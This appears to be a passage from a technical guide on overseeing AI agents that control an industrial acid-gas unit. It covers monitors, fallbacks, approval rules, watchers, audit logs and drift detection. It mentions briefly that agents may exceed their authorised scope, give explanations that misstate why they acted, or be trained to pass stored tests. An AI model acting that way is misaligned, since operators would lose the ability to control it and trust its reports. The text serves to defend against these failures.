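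Each takeover also interrupts the unit that fills the tank. If the agent regained control as soon as the level dropped below 3.55 m, the two controllers might alternate every few minutes, so control should return at a lower level, perhaps 3 m. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier variant in which the safe controller sends some information to the complex one to reduce unnecessary takeovers. The monitor needs little computing power if its condition is worked out in advance, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) warns that such conditions become overcautious when the safety proofs behind them are restrictive.

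The 3.55 m threshold is reliable only if the model of the tank is accurate. In each row of the next table, the measured level is just under 3.55 m at one check, so the monitor leaves the agent in control, and the valve is fully open until the next check.

| Actual condition | Level when the valve has closed |
|---|---|
| Everything matches the model | 3.95 m |
| The transmitter reads 0.3 m too low | 4.25 m |
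| A pipe missing from the model adds 1 m³ a minute | 4.25 m, and still rising |
| The valve sticks and takes 8 minutes to close | 4.55 m |

The tank overfills in three cases, even though the monitor and the verified controller work as designed in every case. The plant should therefore regularly measure how long the valve takes to move, and keep an independent high-level trip.

Engineers have to design the switching condition separately for each system, and this would be much harder for the acid-gas unit than for the tank. Whether the unit can recover depends partly on how much H₂S remains in the circulating solvent, which the laboratory measures only once a shift. A monitor would have to estimate that amount between samples, or assume the worst case and take over often.

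### Choosing a fallback

Stopping the agent ends its commands but leaves the plant in the state they created. Suppose the agent raises the solvent flow to 220 m³ an hour and crashes before increasing the steam. The watchdog removes the agent, and the DCS holds the last setpoints. The unit stays at the low steam-to-solvent ratio from the hazard review's wrong-order case until an operator corrects it. Even then, poorly cleaned solvent will still be circulating.

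| Fallback | When it suits | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last values | The plant has tested them as steady settings, and conditions change slowly | The agent stopped partway through a move |
| Conventional control | Its instruments work, and the plant is within the range in which engineers tested it | It uses the same faulty sensor as the agent |
| Shutdown | Neither of the others is safe, or there is too little time | Stopping creates a hazard of its own, for instance in the units upstream |

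During the narrow-limits stage, holding the last values is reasonable because the operators have already tested the lowest steam setting by hand. With the full ranges, returning to a preset pair, such as 24 tonnes of steam and 200 m³ of solvent, is safer. Rockwell's settings let engineers choose a different response for each type of failure, such as holding the last value, using a preset value or switching to manual control. On the acid-gas unit, conventional temperature control could take over if the agent stopped communicating, and the preset pair could apply if the temperature sensor failed as well.

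The choice also depends on how fast the hazard is developing. When the solvent transmitter failed in the earlier example, the H₂S rose from the alarm at 4 ppm to the trip at 10 ppm in 9 minutes. The solvent takes half an hour to circulate, so conventional steam control cannot clean it in time, and the plant should reduce the raw gas flow or shut the unit down.

### What the agencies advise

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partner agencies ask companies to give every process that uses AI a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise companies to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI system's output falls below safety or performance requirements. They want companies' safety procedures and incident plans to cover AI failures and ways to bypass or replace the AI system.

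The guidance gives no values for the thresholds, which would differ from plant to plant. On the acid-gas unit, the agent might be removed from control if H₂S in the treated gas stayed above 4 ppm for two minutes, or if the agent's H₂S prediction was wrong by more than 1 ppm for ten minutes.

The agencies recommend that purchasing contracts specify when the company can disable or enable AI features, "with control given to the operator". Here "operator" could mean the company that runs the plant, so a contract that followed this wording might still leave the person on shift unable to turn those features on or off. The plant should ask for terms that give control to both the company and the person on shift.

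Later advice covers AI that becomes unavailable for reasons unrelated to the plant. Suppliers often meter language model use in tokens, which are small units of text, and customers can run out. ExecutiveGov's *CISA, Allies Issue AI Token Consumption Guidance* reports that CISA and four allied agencies want infrastructure companies to keep manual fallbacks ready for when this happens. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that in May 2026 CISA also asked them to plan for disconnecting their control systems from outside networks during a cyberattack and running safely for weeks or months. An AI agent on a supplier's servers would be unavailable throughout. Manual fallback might then need extra staff, even if one busy operator could manage it for a night.

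CISA also advised rehearsing the move to manual operation. A fallback can break without anyone noticing, because the plant doesn't use it from day to day. Someone might retune the temperature controller for a different feed, or disconnect its sensor during maintenance. If such faults occur at a rate of λ a year and the plant finds and repairs them only at tests T years apart, the average chance that the fallback is broken when the plant needs it is roughly:

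λ × T/2

If the fallback develops one hidden fault every five years, λ is 0.2 per year. A yearly test then leaves a 10 per cent chance that the fallback will not work when needed, and a monthly test reduces this to less than 1 per cent. The test has to run the unit on the fallback for several hours, long enough for the solvent to circulate a few times, because pressing the button and checking the screen would not reveal a badly tuned controller.

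## Rules for actions an AI agent starts itself

Overrides and fallbacks limit the damage after an agent has done something wrong. The people running the plant also have to decide beforehand which actions the agent may start without asking. PERA calls an action the agent starts itself an *initiative*, and this section uses the word for any action that no person requested at that moment.

Most actions that an agent starts itself are routine. For example, the acid-gas agent raises the steam from 24 to 24.2 tonnes an hour without being asked, within a range that managers approved months earlier. Other actions begin with an event in the plant. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that receive reports of events from a *digital twin*, a software counterpart of the equipment, and respond with commands that the twin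 passes to the real machines.

### Four rules

A plant can apply one of four rules to each kind of initiative.

| Rule | What the agent does | If the operator does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Propose and wait | Recommends an action and carries it out only after approval | Nothing happens |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces an action and carries it out after a set time | The action goes ahead |
| Act and report | Acts at once and tells the operator afterwards | The action has already happened |
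| Never act | May send a warning but cannot carry out the action | Nothing happens |

The last column is important because operators are often too busy to answer any agent, for example when they are on the phone about another unit. Under "act unless vetoed", the agent then goes ahead, and nobody can tell later whether the operator agreed or never saw the message.

The veto period therefore has to be long enough for someone to use it. The supervising operator in the earlier transmitter example needed 11 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and decide. A two-minute veto period would end before that operator had looked at the right screen, but an 11-minute one might delay the action too long for the process.

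Engineers can compare the time an operator needs to notice the agent's message, check it and decide (R) with the time for which the action would still be useful (A). If R is shorter than A, the operator can make the decision. The agent should wait for approval if wrongly doing nothing would be safer than wrongly acting. If wrongly acting would be safer, the agent should give the operator time to veto the action and go ahead if nobody answers. If R is longer than A, the operator cannot answer in time, so the plant has to let the agent act and report, or give the job to conventional automation.

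Time is only one consideration. Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model* recommends sorting AI decisions by consequence, reversibility and uncertainty. In a process plant, reversing a command can be much quicker than reversing its effect. A steam valve reopens in seconds, but solvent that was poorly cleaned while the valve was closed takes half an hour to go round the circuit once.

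The next table applies the rules to the acid-gas unit. The agent's approved range covers the first action, and the plant would have to review any permission to take the others.

| Action | If it is wrong | Reversible? | Time available | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the steam between 22 and 26 t/h | Wasted steam, or a little more H₂S | Yes, in about an hour | Minutes | Act and report |
| Lower the H₂S target for one shift because richer gas is coming | Wasted steam | Yes | 30 minutes | Act unless vetoed |
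| Change to the standby solvent pump because the running one vibrates | Brief loss of solvent flow | Yes | Hours | Propose and wait |
| Drain solvent that seems contaminated | Loss of good solvent | No | Hours | Propose and wait |
| Shut off the steam when the solvent stops flowing | Lost production | Yes, after a restart | A few minutes | Act and report |
| Restart the unit after a trip | Gas and steam enter a unit that may still be faulty | Not reliably | Hours | Never act |
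| Bypass a trip or change an alarm limit | Lost protection | Only if someone notices | Hours | Never act |

The agent should have less authority when there is uncertainty while the plant is running. For example, if the agent's H₂S reading disagrees with the SIS's analyser, the DCS can return the agent's routine steam changes to "propose and wait". Manufacturing Today also argues that confidence earned in one activity does not justify autonomy in another. A year of good steam settings is little evidence that the agent can recognise contaminated solvent.

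"Never act" has to mean that the agent has no access, because an agent may misapply an instruction in its prompt. Agents can also exceed their authorised scope outside process plants. Manufacturing Today warns against letting an agent trained on common supply shortages improvise when its options conflict with regulations or promises to customers. In a plant, the risk depends on the agent's access. The DCS would reject a steam setpoint of 30 tonnes an hour, but an agent with an account on the engineering workstation could change the limit.

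### An emergency with no time to ask

In an invented example, the coupling between a solvent pump and its motor breaks at 3 a.m. The motor keeps turning, so the interlock that shuts off the steam when the motor stops does not act. Solvent stops flowing through the reboiler, and the steam will overheat what remains. After 6 minutes, the reboiler starts to fail and could release poisonous vapour.

Within half a minute, the agent detects the fault from the falling flow, rising temperature and drop in motor current. It asks to shut off the steam. The operator is dealing with a compressor trip on another unit, sees the request 4 minutes later and takes 2 minutes to check it. The operator approves it at 6.5 minutes, after the damage has begun. An agent with permission to act could have shut off the steam in the first minute.

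The agent might be wrong, so the plant has to weigh the two mistakes. Suppose shutting off the steam costs 6 hours of production whether or not the pump has failed, while a failed reboiler costs three weeks, or 504 hours. If p is the probability that the pump really has failed, acting costs less when:

504 × p > 6, so p > 1.2%

But if an agent acted on such weak evidence, most of the shutdowns it started would be false alarms. Counting only hours of lost production leaves out the hazards of shutting down and restarting, and the danger to people from a release. The plant should include both before it chooses a threshold.

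A simpler remedy is to have an interlock measure the solvent flow instead of monitoring the motor. It would shut off the steam without AI, and interlocks could handle most other emergencies that engineers can describe in advance. An agent's main advantage is in emergencies they did not foresee, but nobody will have tested it on those either. A cautious policy would let the agent act alone only to reduce the heat or gas entering the unit, and leave increases and restarts to people. Even reductions are not always safe, because less steam leaves more H₂S in the treated gas, and the plant then relies on the SIS to close the export valve.

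Software can do some of the checking when a person is too slow. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a language model should plan the recovery from a fault and that a separate validator should use either formal rules or a simulation to check every proposal before it reaches the equipment. The tutorial lists delay among the constraints on such systems, so the check has to fit within the time available. A validator can also miss faults that the designers didn't foresee. If its simulation assumed that the pump turns whenever the motor does, it could approve more steam for an empty pipe.

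### What PERA asks an agent to report

Under PERA, an agent must at least tell the operator "after the fact" about any initiative it takes and why. Rathwell worries that an operator who does not understand what the agent is doing will become confused and lose control. He does not expect people to follow every move. In his slides for PERA, an agent exchanges data with the control system at millions of bits a second, while an operator with a screen and keyboard manages only a few bits a second.

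A report after the fact is adequate for small changes to the steam, but not for actions that nobody can reverse. Suppose the agent drains 20 m³ of solvent because a laboratory result shows contamination, and reports this accurately a minute later. The operator knows that the laboratory mixed up two samples, but the solvent has already gone. Even for a reversible action, the report has to arrive while reversing it would still help. PERA sets no deadline, so a summary at the end of the shift would satisfy its wording.

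The reasons an agent gives for its actions are harder to rely on. A learned controller produces a number, and the sentence that explains it may come from separate software. A language model can write its own explanation, but that is another output and may not describe what caused the action. Suppose the agent learned from records in which the night shift used less steam. At 10 p.m. it cuts the steam and reports "regenerator temperature above target". The temperature is above target, but the agent would have cut the steam anyway because of the time.

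Engineers can test such an explanation by rerunning the decision with the temperature set to its target and every other input unchanged. If the agent still cuts the steam, the high temperature was not needed to cause the cut. They can then change the clock to 10 a.m. and see whether the agent still cuts the steam. These tests take time and require a stored copy of the inputs, so they are more useful to an investigation than to the operator on shift. CISA and its partners recommend exploring tools that explain AI decisions, but consider it an open question whether those tools are adequate for industrial plants.

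Rathwell suggests that people may also need an estimate of how likely an agent's answer is to be correct. The plant would have to check these estimates against results. If the agent rated 100 actions as 90 per cent likely to be right, about 90 of them should be.

### Independent watchers

PERA also calls for "watcher" applications, which are independent of the agent and report its unusual actions or communications to the operator. Unlike the runtime monitors described earlier, watchers cannot take control away from the agent. Rathwell notes that plants have used similar systems with conventional control for decades.

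A watcher avoids relying on the agent to report its own mistakes, but somebody has to define "unusual". The acid-gas agent sends a steam setpoint every minute, or 43,200 in a 30-day month. If the watcher reports the most unusual 1 per cent, the operator receives 432 reports a month. If only one of those reports concerns a dangerously wrong setpoint, the other 431 are false alarms. For this reason, CISA recommends comparing an AI system's false positives with its true positives.

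A watcher can also miss a wrong action that looks normal. For example, 24 tonnes of steam an hour is the most common setting on the unit, but it is wrong if H₂S in the raw gas has just doubled. The watcher should check results as well as commands, using the SIS's analyser where possible. It can then ignore most unusual but harmless actions and report when H₂S in the treated gas stays above the level the agent predicted.

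### What the record should contain

The control system should record each action an agent starts itself, because an agent that writes its own record can leave out its errors. OPC UA, a communications standard for industrial equipment, provides a precedent. According to the OPC Foundation, the system should generate an audit event for every change to an alarm limit.

CISA and its partners advise logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps, under an identity separate from those of people and ordinary machines. If an agent made a steam change using an operator's login, the change would look like the operator's decision. The record of the emergency on the acid-gas unit could contain the following.

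| What investigators need to know | Where the record comes from |
|---|---|
| Which readings the agent received, and how old they were | Input log, kept outside the agent |
| Which version, prompt and permissions were in force | Change-management system |
| What the agent requested and what the DCS accepted | DCS |
| What the steam valve did | Valve position sensor |
| What the operator saw, and when the operator responded | Log of the operator's screen |
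| Why the agent says it acted | The agent's explanation, marked as unverified |

Engineers can reproduce the decision of a controller that has no randomness if they have its inputs and version. For a language model, they also need the full output and the settings that produced it. They may still be unable to reproduce the decision, but they will know from the output what it was.

### How many messages an operator can handle

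Agents' requests and reports compete with alarms for the operator's attention. exida's *When is an alarm not an alarm?* explains how the alarm-management standard ISA-18.2 distinguishes alarms from other notifications. An alarm indicates an abnormal condition that needs a timely response. A *prompt* also needs a timely response but belongs to normal operation, for example when someone has to authorise a step. A *notice* needs no timely response. An agent's routine request for approval is therefore a prompt, and its report afterwards is usually a notice. ISA's *Guidelines for Non-alarm Notifications* (2023) gives advice on prompts and notices.

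*Why is alarm management an issue?*, from the British safety regulator HSE, includes among its principles a defined response for every alarm. A report that needs no response should therefore not flash and sound like an alarm.

The best-known limits apply to alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes at each console and rates more than two in that time as poor. The target gives the operator time to assess an alarm, act and see the process recover. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) summarises figures from EEMUA 191, a widely used industry guide. Under these figures, one alarm every five minutes is manageable, more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable, and alarms should take up no more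 than a third of an operator's time.

These figures are rough and come from earlier editions of EEMUA's guide, *Alarm Systems*, now in its fourth edition (2024). Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* explains that the targets in the standards and the guide are based largely on the experience of the companies that helped write them.

They still show how quickly agents could fill an operator's time. Suppose the operator's three units have five agents in total, and each agent sends nine messages an hour.

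| Message | Per agent, each hour | Five agents, each hour | Time for each | Operator's time, each hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal awaiting approval | 2 | 10 | 2 min | 20 min |
| Action open to veto | 1 | 5 | 1 min | 5 min |
| Report of an action | 6 | 30 | 10 s | 5 min |
| **Total** | **9** | **45** | | **30 min** |

Together, the five agents send 7.5 messages every ten minutes, which takes up half the operator's time even when there are no alarms. Each agent sends few messages, so a review that considered each one separately might approve all five.

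Some control rooms had no spare capacity even without AI agents. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) reports a survey of 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. In normal operation, about a third had less than one alarm every ten minutes, about a quarter had one or two, and the remaining two-fifths or so had more. The survey is more than 20 years old, so a plant should count its own alarms before adding agents.

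An upset is worse because every agent reacts at once. If each of the five sends three messages in ten minutes and the DCS raises eight alarms, the operator receives 23 messages and alarms. The IChemE Safety Centre defines an alarm flood as more than ten alarms in ten minutes. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) warns that an upset on a distillation column can raise tens or hundreds of alarms. It also reports that operators at the Milford Haven refinery in Wales gave up on their alarm system before the 1994 explosion.

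The Energy Institute recommends suppressing less urgent notifications in abnormal situations. This is sensible for reports but dangerous for "act unless vetoed", because the agent would treat silence as consent when the operator never received the message. During an alarm flood, the DCS should therefore return those actions to "propose and wait" until the rate drops below five alarms in ten minutes, the point at which the IChemE Safety Centre considers a flood over.

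During normal operation, the plant can send routine reports to a log, which leaves 15 messages an hour. If eight of the ten proposals concern small, reversible changes, the plant can also let the agents make those changes and report them in the log. The operator then receives seven messages an hour and spends 9 minutes on them instead of 30. But dropping an approval also removes a check on the agent.

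### Should a person approve each action?

An approval step lets operators use information the agent lacks, such as the smell of a leak. This is the best argument for the advice from CISA and its partners to limit what AI controls without a human in the loop. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against other evidence, including their own senses. The agencies add that human oversight keeps people trained for emergencies.

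One suggestion for AI that changes control logic is to use safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to determine when a person must intervene. This would not require a signature on every setpoint. On the acid-gas unit, it could mean that the agent needs approval to adjust the steam only when the treated gas is above 4 ppm.

Vimal Kapur, chief executive of Honeywell Technologies, told a conference in November 2026 that refineries, hospitals and data centres mostly run themselves, "maybe 95%", and leave the exceptions to a person (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Honeywell Technologies CEO says 50 years of automation have gotten too complex*). He thinks 50 years of added software and equipment have made those systems too complex for people to follow.

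If he is right, requiring approval delays the response and adds little judgement. An operator who cannot understand an exception can only guess whether to approve the agent's response, and may take several minutes to decide. Process plants already accept part of this argument, since the SIS shuts valves without operator approval. Approving large numbers of sound recommendations also encourages automation bias, and Manufacturing Today warns that the person's role can become "ceremonial".

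Kapur gave no measurements, however, and Honeywell sells both the automation and the AI that goes on top of it. He cited a recent incident as an example of this complexity but did not identify it. Lichtenberg lists incidents he may have meant, including a halt to US air traffic and an outage of Microsoft's office software, but neither of those involved a process plant. An agent also adds software, which Kapur himself considers part of the problem. He is also less committed to autonomy than the argument suggests, since in April he expected to build systems that were "more augmented and less autonomous". He and the agencies could probably agree on an agent that advises during difficult upsets and acts alone on small adjustments.

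In the harder cases, whether to require approval depends on how often it stops a wrong action and how often it delays a right one. Suppose that in 1,000 simulated upsets the agent proposes 10 wrong actions and 990 right ones. Operators reject 4 of the wrong actions but approve 30 of the right ones too late. Approval has prevented 4 errors and caused 30 harmful delays, so it is worthwhile only if an average error does more than 7.5 times as much harm as an average delay (30/4). Draining solvent by mistake might do that much more harm than draining it late, but with a dry reboiler, shutting off the steam late could do more harm than shutting it off by mistake.

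The plant needs to measure these numbers separately for each kind of action, in realistic drills where the agent is sometimes wrong and the crew does not know when. Little of this evidence is public, and Borouge and Honeywell have published only projected gains. *From Detection to Action* (2026) examines whether language-model agents can find effective corrective actions within a reasonable time, in both advisory and closed-loop use. An answer would help with the comparison, but the plant would also need to know how many of the agent's mistakes an operator would have caught.

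### Responsibility for an emergency shutdown

OSHA's requirement to make qualified operators responsible for emergency shutdown also affects what an agent may do. The eCFR text gives the purpose, a safe and timely shutdown, but does not specify how much of the work a machine may do.

The OSHA rule probably allows a machine to carry out a shutdown while a qualified operator remains responsible for making sure that one happens when it should. A strict reading would forbid automatic shutdowns altogether, but the same rule requires employers to maintain emergency shutdown systems and interlocks. OSHA might still treat a learned agent differently from a trip with a documented setting.

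On this reading, an agent may warn that shutdown conditions are close, recommend a shutdown and prepare the displays that the operator will need. If the plant has reviewed the permission, the agent may also start a shutdown, as an addition to the operator and the SIS. It may not delay, cancel or reset a shutdown. The plant may not use the agent's speed as a reason to relieve the operator of the duty to shut down. When the coupling breaks, the agent can shut off the steam, but the operator still has to decide whether the rest of the unit must stop, and needs the authority to stop it without consulting the agent or a manager.

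In some plants, an operator who responds to an alarm is part of a safety instrumented system. The British edition of IEC 61511 allows this, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. If an agent took over that response, a learned model would become part of a safety function, and the plant would have to demonstrate the model's reliability to the same standard.

Responsibility is least clear under "act unless vetoed". Suppose one operator oversees five agents. One agent announces an action while the operator is busy with an alarm, the operator does not object, and the action damages the unit. Blaming the operator would make one person answerable for every message from all five agents. The manager who authorised the rule decided that silence would count as consent, and should answer for that decision. Manufacturing Today recommends a named owner for each area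 of decisions handed to AI. The plant can record that person's name in the change request, with the rule and the length of the veto period.

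## Detecting changes that nobody proposed

Management of change starts with a request, so it misses any change that nobody notices. Suppose the acid-gas agent has been running for two years under an approval that lets it set the steam itself and recommend solvent flows, which the operators accept or reject. In that time, a heat exchanger has fouled, the supplier has replaced the model on its servers, the operators have stopped reading the recommendations, and three of the eight people who used to run the unit by hand have retired. Nobody filed a request for any of this, and the approval still describes the unit as it was before these changes.

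The table shows how the plant could detect each of these changes. The limits are examples.

| What changed | What to measure | How often | What reopens the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plant around the model | Error in the agent's H₂S predictions | Every shift | A running total of errors above 1 ppm, unless the analyser is at fault |
| The supplier's model | Version, settings and answers to stored test cases | Daily, or weekly for a language model's test cases | Any difference that the plant did not approve |
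| How carefully operators check | Rejection rate, time spent on each decision, share of planted errors caught | Monthly; planted errors every quarter | Operators catch fewer errors than the approval assumed |
| Staffing and manual skill | Operators on each shift, each operator's hours in manual control, drill times | Monthly; drills every quarter | A shift on which nobody has recently run the unit by hand, or more than one drill in ten over 12 minutes |

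All of these measurements need a baseline. CISA and its partners advise plants to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, and to record a "known good state". The best time to do both is when managers approve the system.

### Finding drift with a running total

A model *drifts* when it gradually loses accuracy as the plant moves away from the conditions in its training data. Suppose the agent predicts the average H₂S in the treated gas for each 12-hour shift. At approval, its errors averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.2 ppm. An exchanger then fouls, which raises the H₂S to an average of 0.2 ppm above the agent's predictions.

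An ordinary control chart raises an alarm when a single error exceeds three standard deviations, here 0.6 ppm. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, this chart needs an average of 44 samples to detect a shift of one standard deviation, which is 22 days on this unit. A *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart needs about 10 samples, or five days, because it adds up small errors:

S = max(0, previous S + error − 0.1)

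The 0.1 ppm is half the drift the engineers want to detect. Subtracting it each time pulls the total back towards zero when the errors are random. The alarm sounds when S exceeds 1 ppm. A second total, with the sign of the error reversed, detects H₂S that is lower than predicted.

| Shift | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (ppm) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
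| Total S (ppm) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

No single error reaches 0.6 ppm, but the total passes 1 ppm on the tenth shift. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, estimates from the chart that the drift began at the first sample after the total was last at zero, which here is shift 1. An engineer can look up what else happened at the plant that day and may find the unrecorded change.

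A lower threshold finds drift sooner but raises more false alarms. The next table uses an approximation from Bourazas's lecture to compare four thresholds.

| Threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in finding a 0.2 ppm drift | Average delay in finding a 0.1 ppm drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 ppm | 1 month | 3 days | 9 days |
| 0.8 ppm | 3 months | 4 days | 13 days |
| 1.0 ppm | 8 months | 5 days | 19 days |
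| 1.2 ppm | 21 months | 6 days | 26 days |

Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1 ppm delays detection of a 0.2 ppm drift by two days and cuts false alarms from about twelve a year to fewer than two. Two more days at 0.2 ppm above the prediction would do little harm on this unit, so 1 ppm is a reasonable choice. For a drift towards a hazard that the SIS does not cover, such as an overheated reboiler, the lower threshold might be worth a false alarm every month. The plant should also keep the ordinary chart, because it detects large, sudden errors slightly sooner.

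These figures assume that each error is independent of the last, which is often untrue in a plant because the same weather or feed can last for days. Bourazas gives an example in which a chart designed for one false alarm every 200 samples produces one every 38, because half of each deviation carries over to the next sample. The usual remedy is to predict the carried-over part and chart only what remains, but this also removes part of any real drift. On the acid-gas unit, if half of each error carried over, the corrected chart would take about two weeks, instead of five days, to detect the 0.2 ppm drift.

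When the alarm sounds, a technician should first check the analyser. If it is accurate, the agent goes back to advisory mode and an engineer opens a change request. Retraining the model straight away would silence the alarm, but it would also adapt the agent to a fouled exchanger that may need cleaning. CISA advises companies to update their models continuously with new plant data. Unless an approved plan covers the retraining, this conflicts with reviewing each update. After a repair or retraining, the engineer can restart the total at 0.5 ppm instead of zero. If the problem is still there, the alarm then sounds after an average of 6 shifts instead of 10, while false alarms become only slightly more frequent.

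Prediction errors do not reveal every kind of drift. The agent may predict the H₂S correctly while using more and more steam to control it, so the plant needs a second chart for the steam used per cubic metre of solvent. A named engineer should read both charts. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which someone examines data collected over days or weeks. The charts need systemic oversight because an operator watching one shift at a time could not pick out a 0.2 ppm drift from errors that normally vary by that much.

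### Checking for a different model

If the model runs on the plant's own server, a program can calculate a *checksum* of the model's file every night. A checksum is a short code that almost certainly changes if anything in the file does. The same program can compare the agent's settings, limits and prompt with the approved copy. On the distillation column, this comparison would have shown by the next morning that an engineer had switched the advisory tool to automatic.

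When a model runs on the supplier's servers, the plant can see only the version number that the supplier reports, and the supplier might change the model without changing the number. CISA wants suppliers to warn plants about improper behaviour, but a supplier that believes its new model is better would see no reason to send a warning, so the contract should require notice of every change. CISA also suggests asking where the supplier hosts its models and whether the product can work on site without a continuous internet connection. If it can, the plant can calculate the model's checksum itself.

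The plant can also test a hosted model by sending it the same stored cases every day, such as a stopped solvent pump or a sudden rise in H₂S. If the model has no randomness, any change in its answers means something has changed. With a language model, whose answers vary, the plant has to compare success rates. Suppose the approved version chose an acceptable action in 95 per cent of runs, and the plant raises an alarm when the model gets 7 or more of 50 cases wrong. An unchanged model would set off the alarm about once in 85 tests, or every 20 months if the plant tests weekly. A model whose success rate had dropped to 80 per cent would set it off in nine out of ten tests. The supplier should not see the cases, because it could then train the model to pass them.

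### What a falling rejection rate means

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 solvent recommendations every quarter. In the first quarter the operators reject 30, and two years later they reject only 5. The agent may have improved, or the operators may have stopped checking the recommendations. The table uses the simplifying assumption that operators reject only wrong recommendations.

| | Wrong recommendations | Rejected | Carried out |
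|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Two years later, if the agent improved | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Two years later, if operators stopped looking | 40 | 5 | 35 |

The last two rows have the same rejection rate, but 2 wrong recommendations are carried out in one and 35 in the other. Gaube and her colleagues treat monitoring as a *signal detection task*, in which people look for signs of a problem among normal variation. The number of rejections depends on how many errors there are and how well people find them, so the plant has to measure the two separately.

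An engineer can measure the agent's errors by rechecking 100 randomly chosen accepted recommendations against what happened afterwards. If the operators had stopped checking recommendations, about 3.5 per cent of those they accepted would be wrong, and the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be only 3 per cent. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the agent has improved.

Trainers can measure how well operators check recommendations by mixing 20 wrong ones with 180 good ones in a simulator, without telling the operators which are which. Some errors should be visible in the readings, and others should conflict with a phone call from the field. In the example, operators caught 75 per cent of the errors in the first quarter. If they are still checking as well as they did then, they should catch about 15 of the 20, but if they have stopped looking, they should catch only two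 or three. Twenty errors are enough to reveal a decline that large, but trainers would need about 150 in each test to reliably detect a drop from 75 per cent to 60.

The trainers should also count how many good recommendations the operators reject. If operators catch fewer errors and reject fewer good recommendations, they have probably become too trusting, and the plant should review its incentives. Gaube and her colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly, and a bonus for saving steam could do this on the acid-gas unit. If operators catch fewer errors but reject more good recommendations, they can no longer tell good recommendations from bad ones and need training.

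As with response times, operators who expect a test probably do better in the simulator than on ordinary shifts. The control system can therefore record which screens operators open on ordinary shifts and how long they take to decide. If a proper check takes two minutes and most approvals take five seconds, the operators are not checking, even if they did well in the simulator. The agent is then setting the solvent flow in practice, and the plant has to either restore the operators' check or review the arrangement as closed-loop control.

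### Evidence on skill loss

CISA warns that relying heavily on AI may cause staff to lose the manual skills they need when it fails, but gives no measurements of how quickly this happens in control rooms. Studies of endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera, measure this skill loss more directly. AI can help them by marking possible growths on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. The researchers examined 1,443 procedures that 19 experienced endoscopists performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced it. The share of procedures in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. Because the study was observational, the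 season, the mix of patients or an existing trend might explain some of the decline.

A later trial in Norway did not find a decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 29.7 per cent of procedures before using AI and 30.0 per cent after its removal. All went through the phases in the same order, so their growing experience could have hidden a loss of skill. Some of the less experienced doctors also performed fewer than 30 procedures in the last phase.

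The two results are compatible if the true decline is small. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction of AI were 0.69 times the earlier odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the ratio for polyps was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). A ratio of about 0.8 falls within both intervals, although the studies measured different things.

Neither study shows how fast a plant operator's skill declines. An endoscopist who uses AI still handles the instrument and looks at every image, whereas an operator whose unit runs in closed-loop mode may not set a flow by hand for months, which suggests that operators would lose more skill. However, an operator can follow a written procedure for taking over two flows, while spotting a small growth depends more on practised perception. The Polish result is still a reason to test operators every quarter,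 because if AI did cause the decline, it did so within a few months.

The plant should record manual hours for each operator, because an average doesn't show who lacks practice. If eight operators log forty hours in a quarter, two people on the day shift may have done all of them. Comparing these records with the staff rota shows whether every shift has someone with recent practice and as many people as the approval assumed. If each of the eight operators does one drill a quarter, the plant gets 32 results a year, slightly more than the 29 successful drills it needs to claim that operators fail no more than one time in ten.

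### Slower checks and their costs

Some changes are too gradual or too scattered for daily monitoring to catch. US plants covered by OSHA's process safety rule already have to make several periodic checks, which they can extend to AI. The rule, published in the eCFR, sets the intervals marked "required" in the table. It doesn't give the hours each check takes, so the hours shown are illustrative estimates for the acid-gas unit.

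| Check | Interval | What it can catch | Staff hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry dates | Set for each temporary permission | A permission that has outlived its purpose | 5 |
| Manual-operation drills | Quarterly for each operator | Lost skill, or a fallback that no longer works | 64 |
| Certification of operating procedures | Yearly (required) | Written steps that operators no longer follow | 16 |
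| Compliance audit | Every three years (required) | Changes made without a request | 27 |
| Hazard-analysis revalidation | Every five years (required) | Small changes that add up | 80 |

The total is 192 hours, or nearly five working weeks for one person, though some of this is work the plant must do anyway. Practising on the real unit also uses extra steam. If each of the eight operators runs the unit by hand for four hours a month, the agent is out of service for 384 hours a year, and the plant loses about 4 per cent of the agent's savings.

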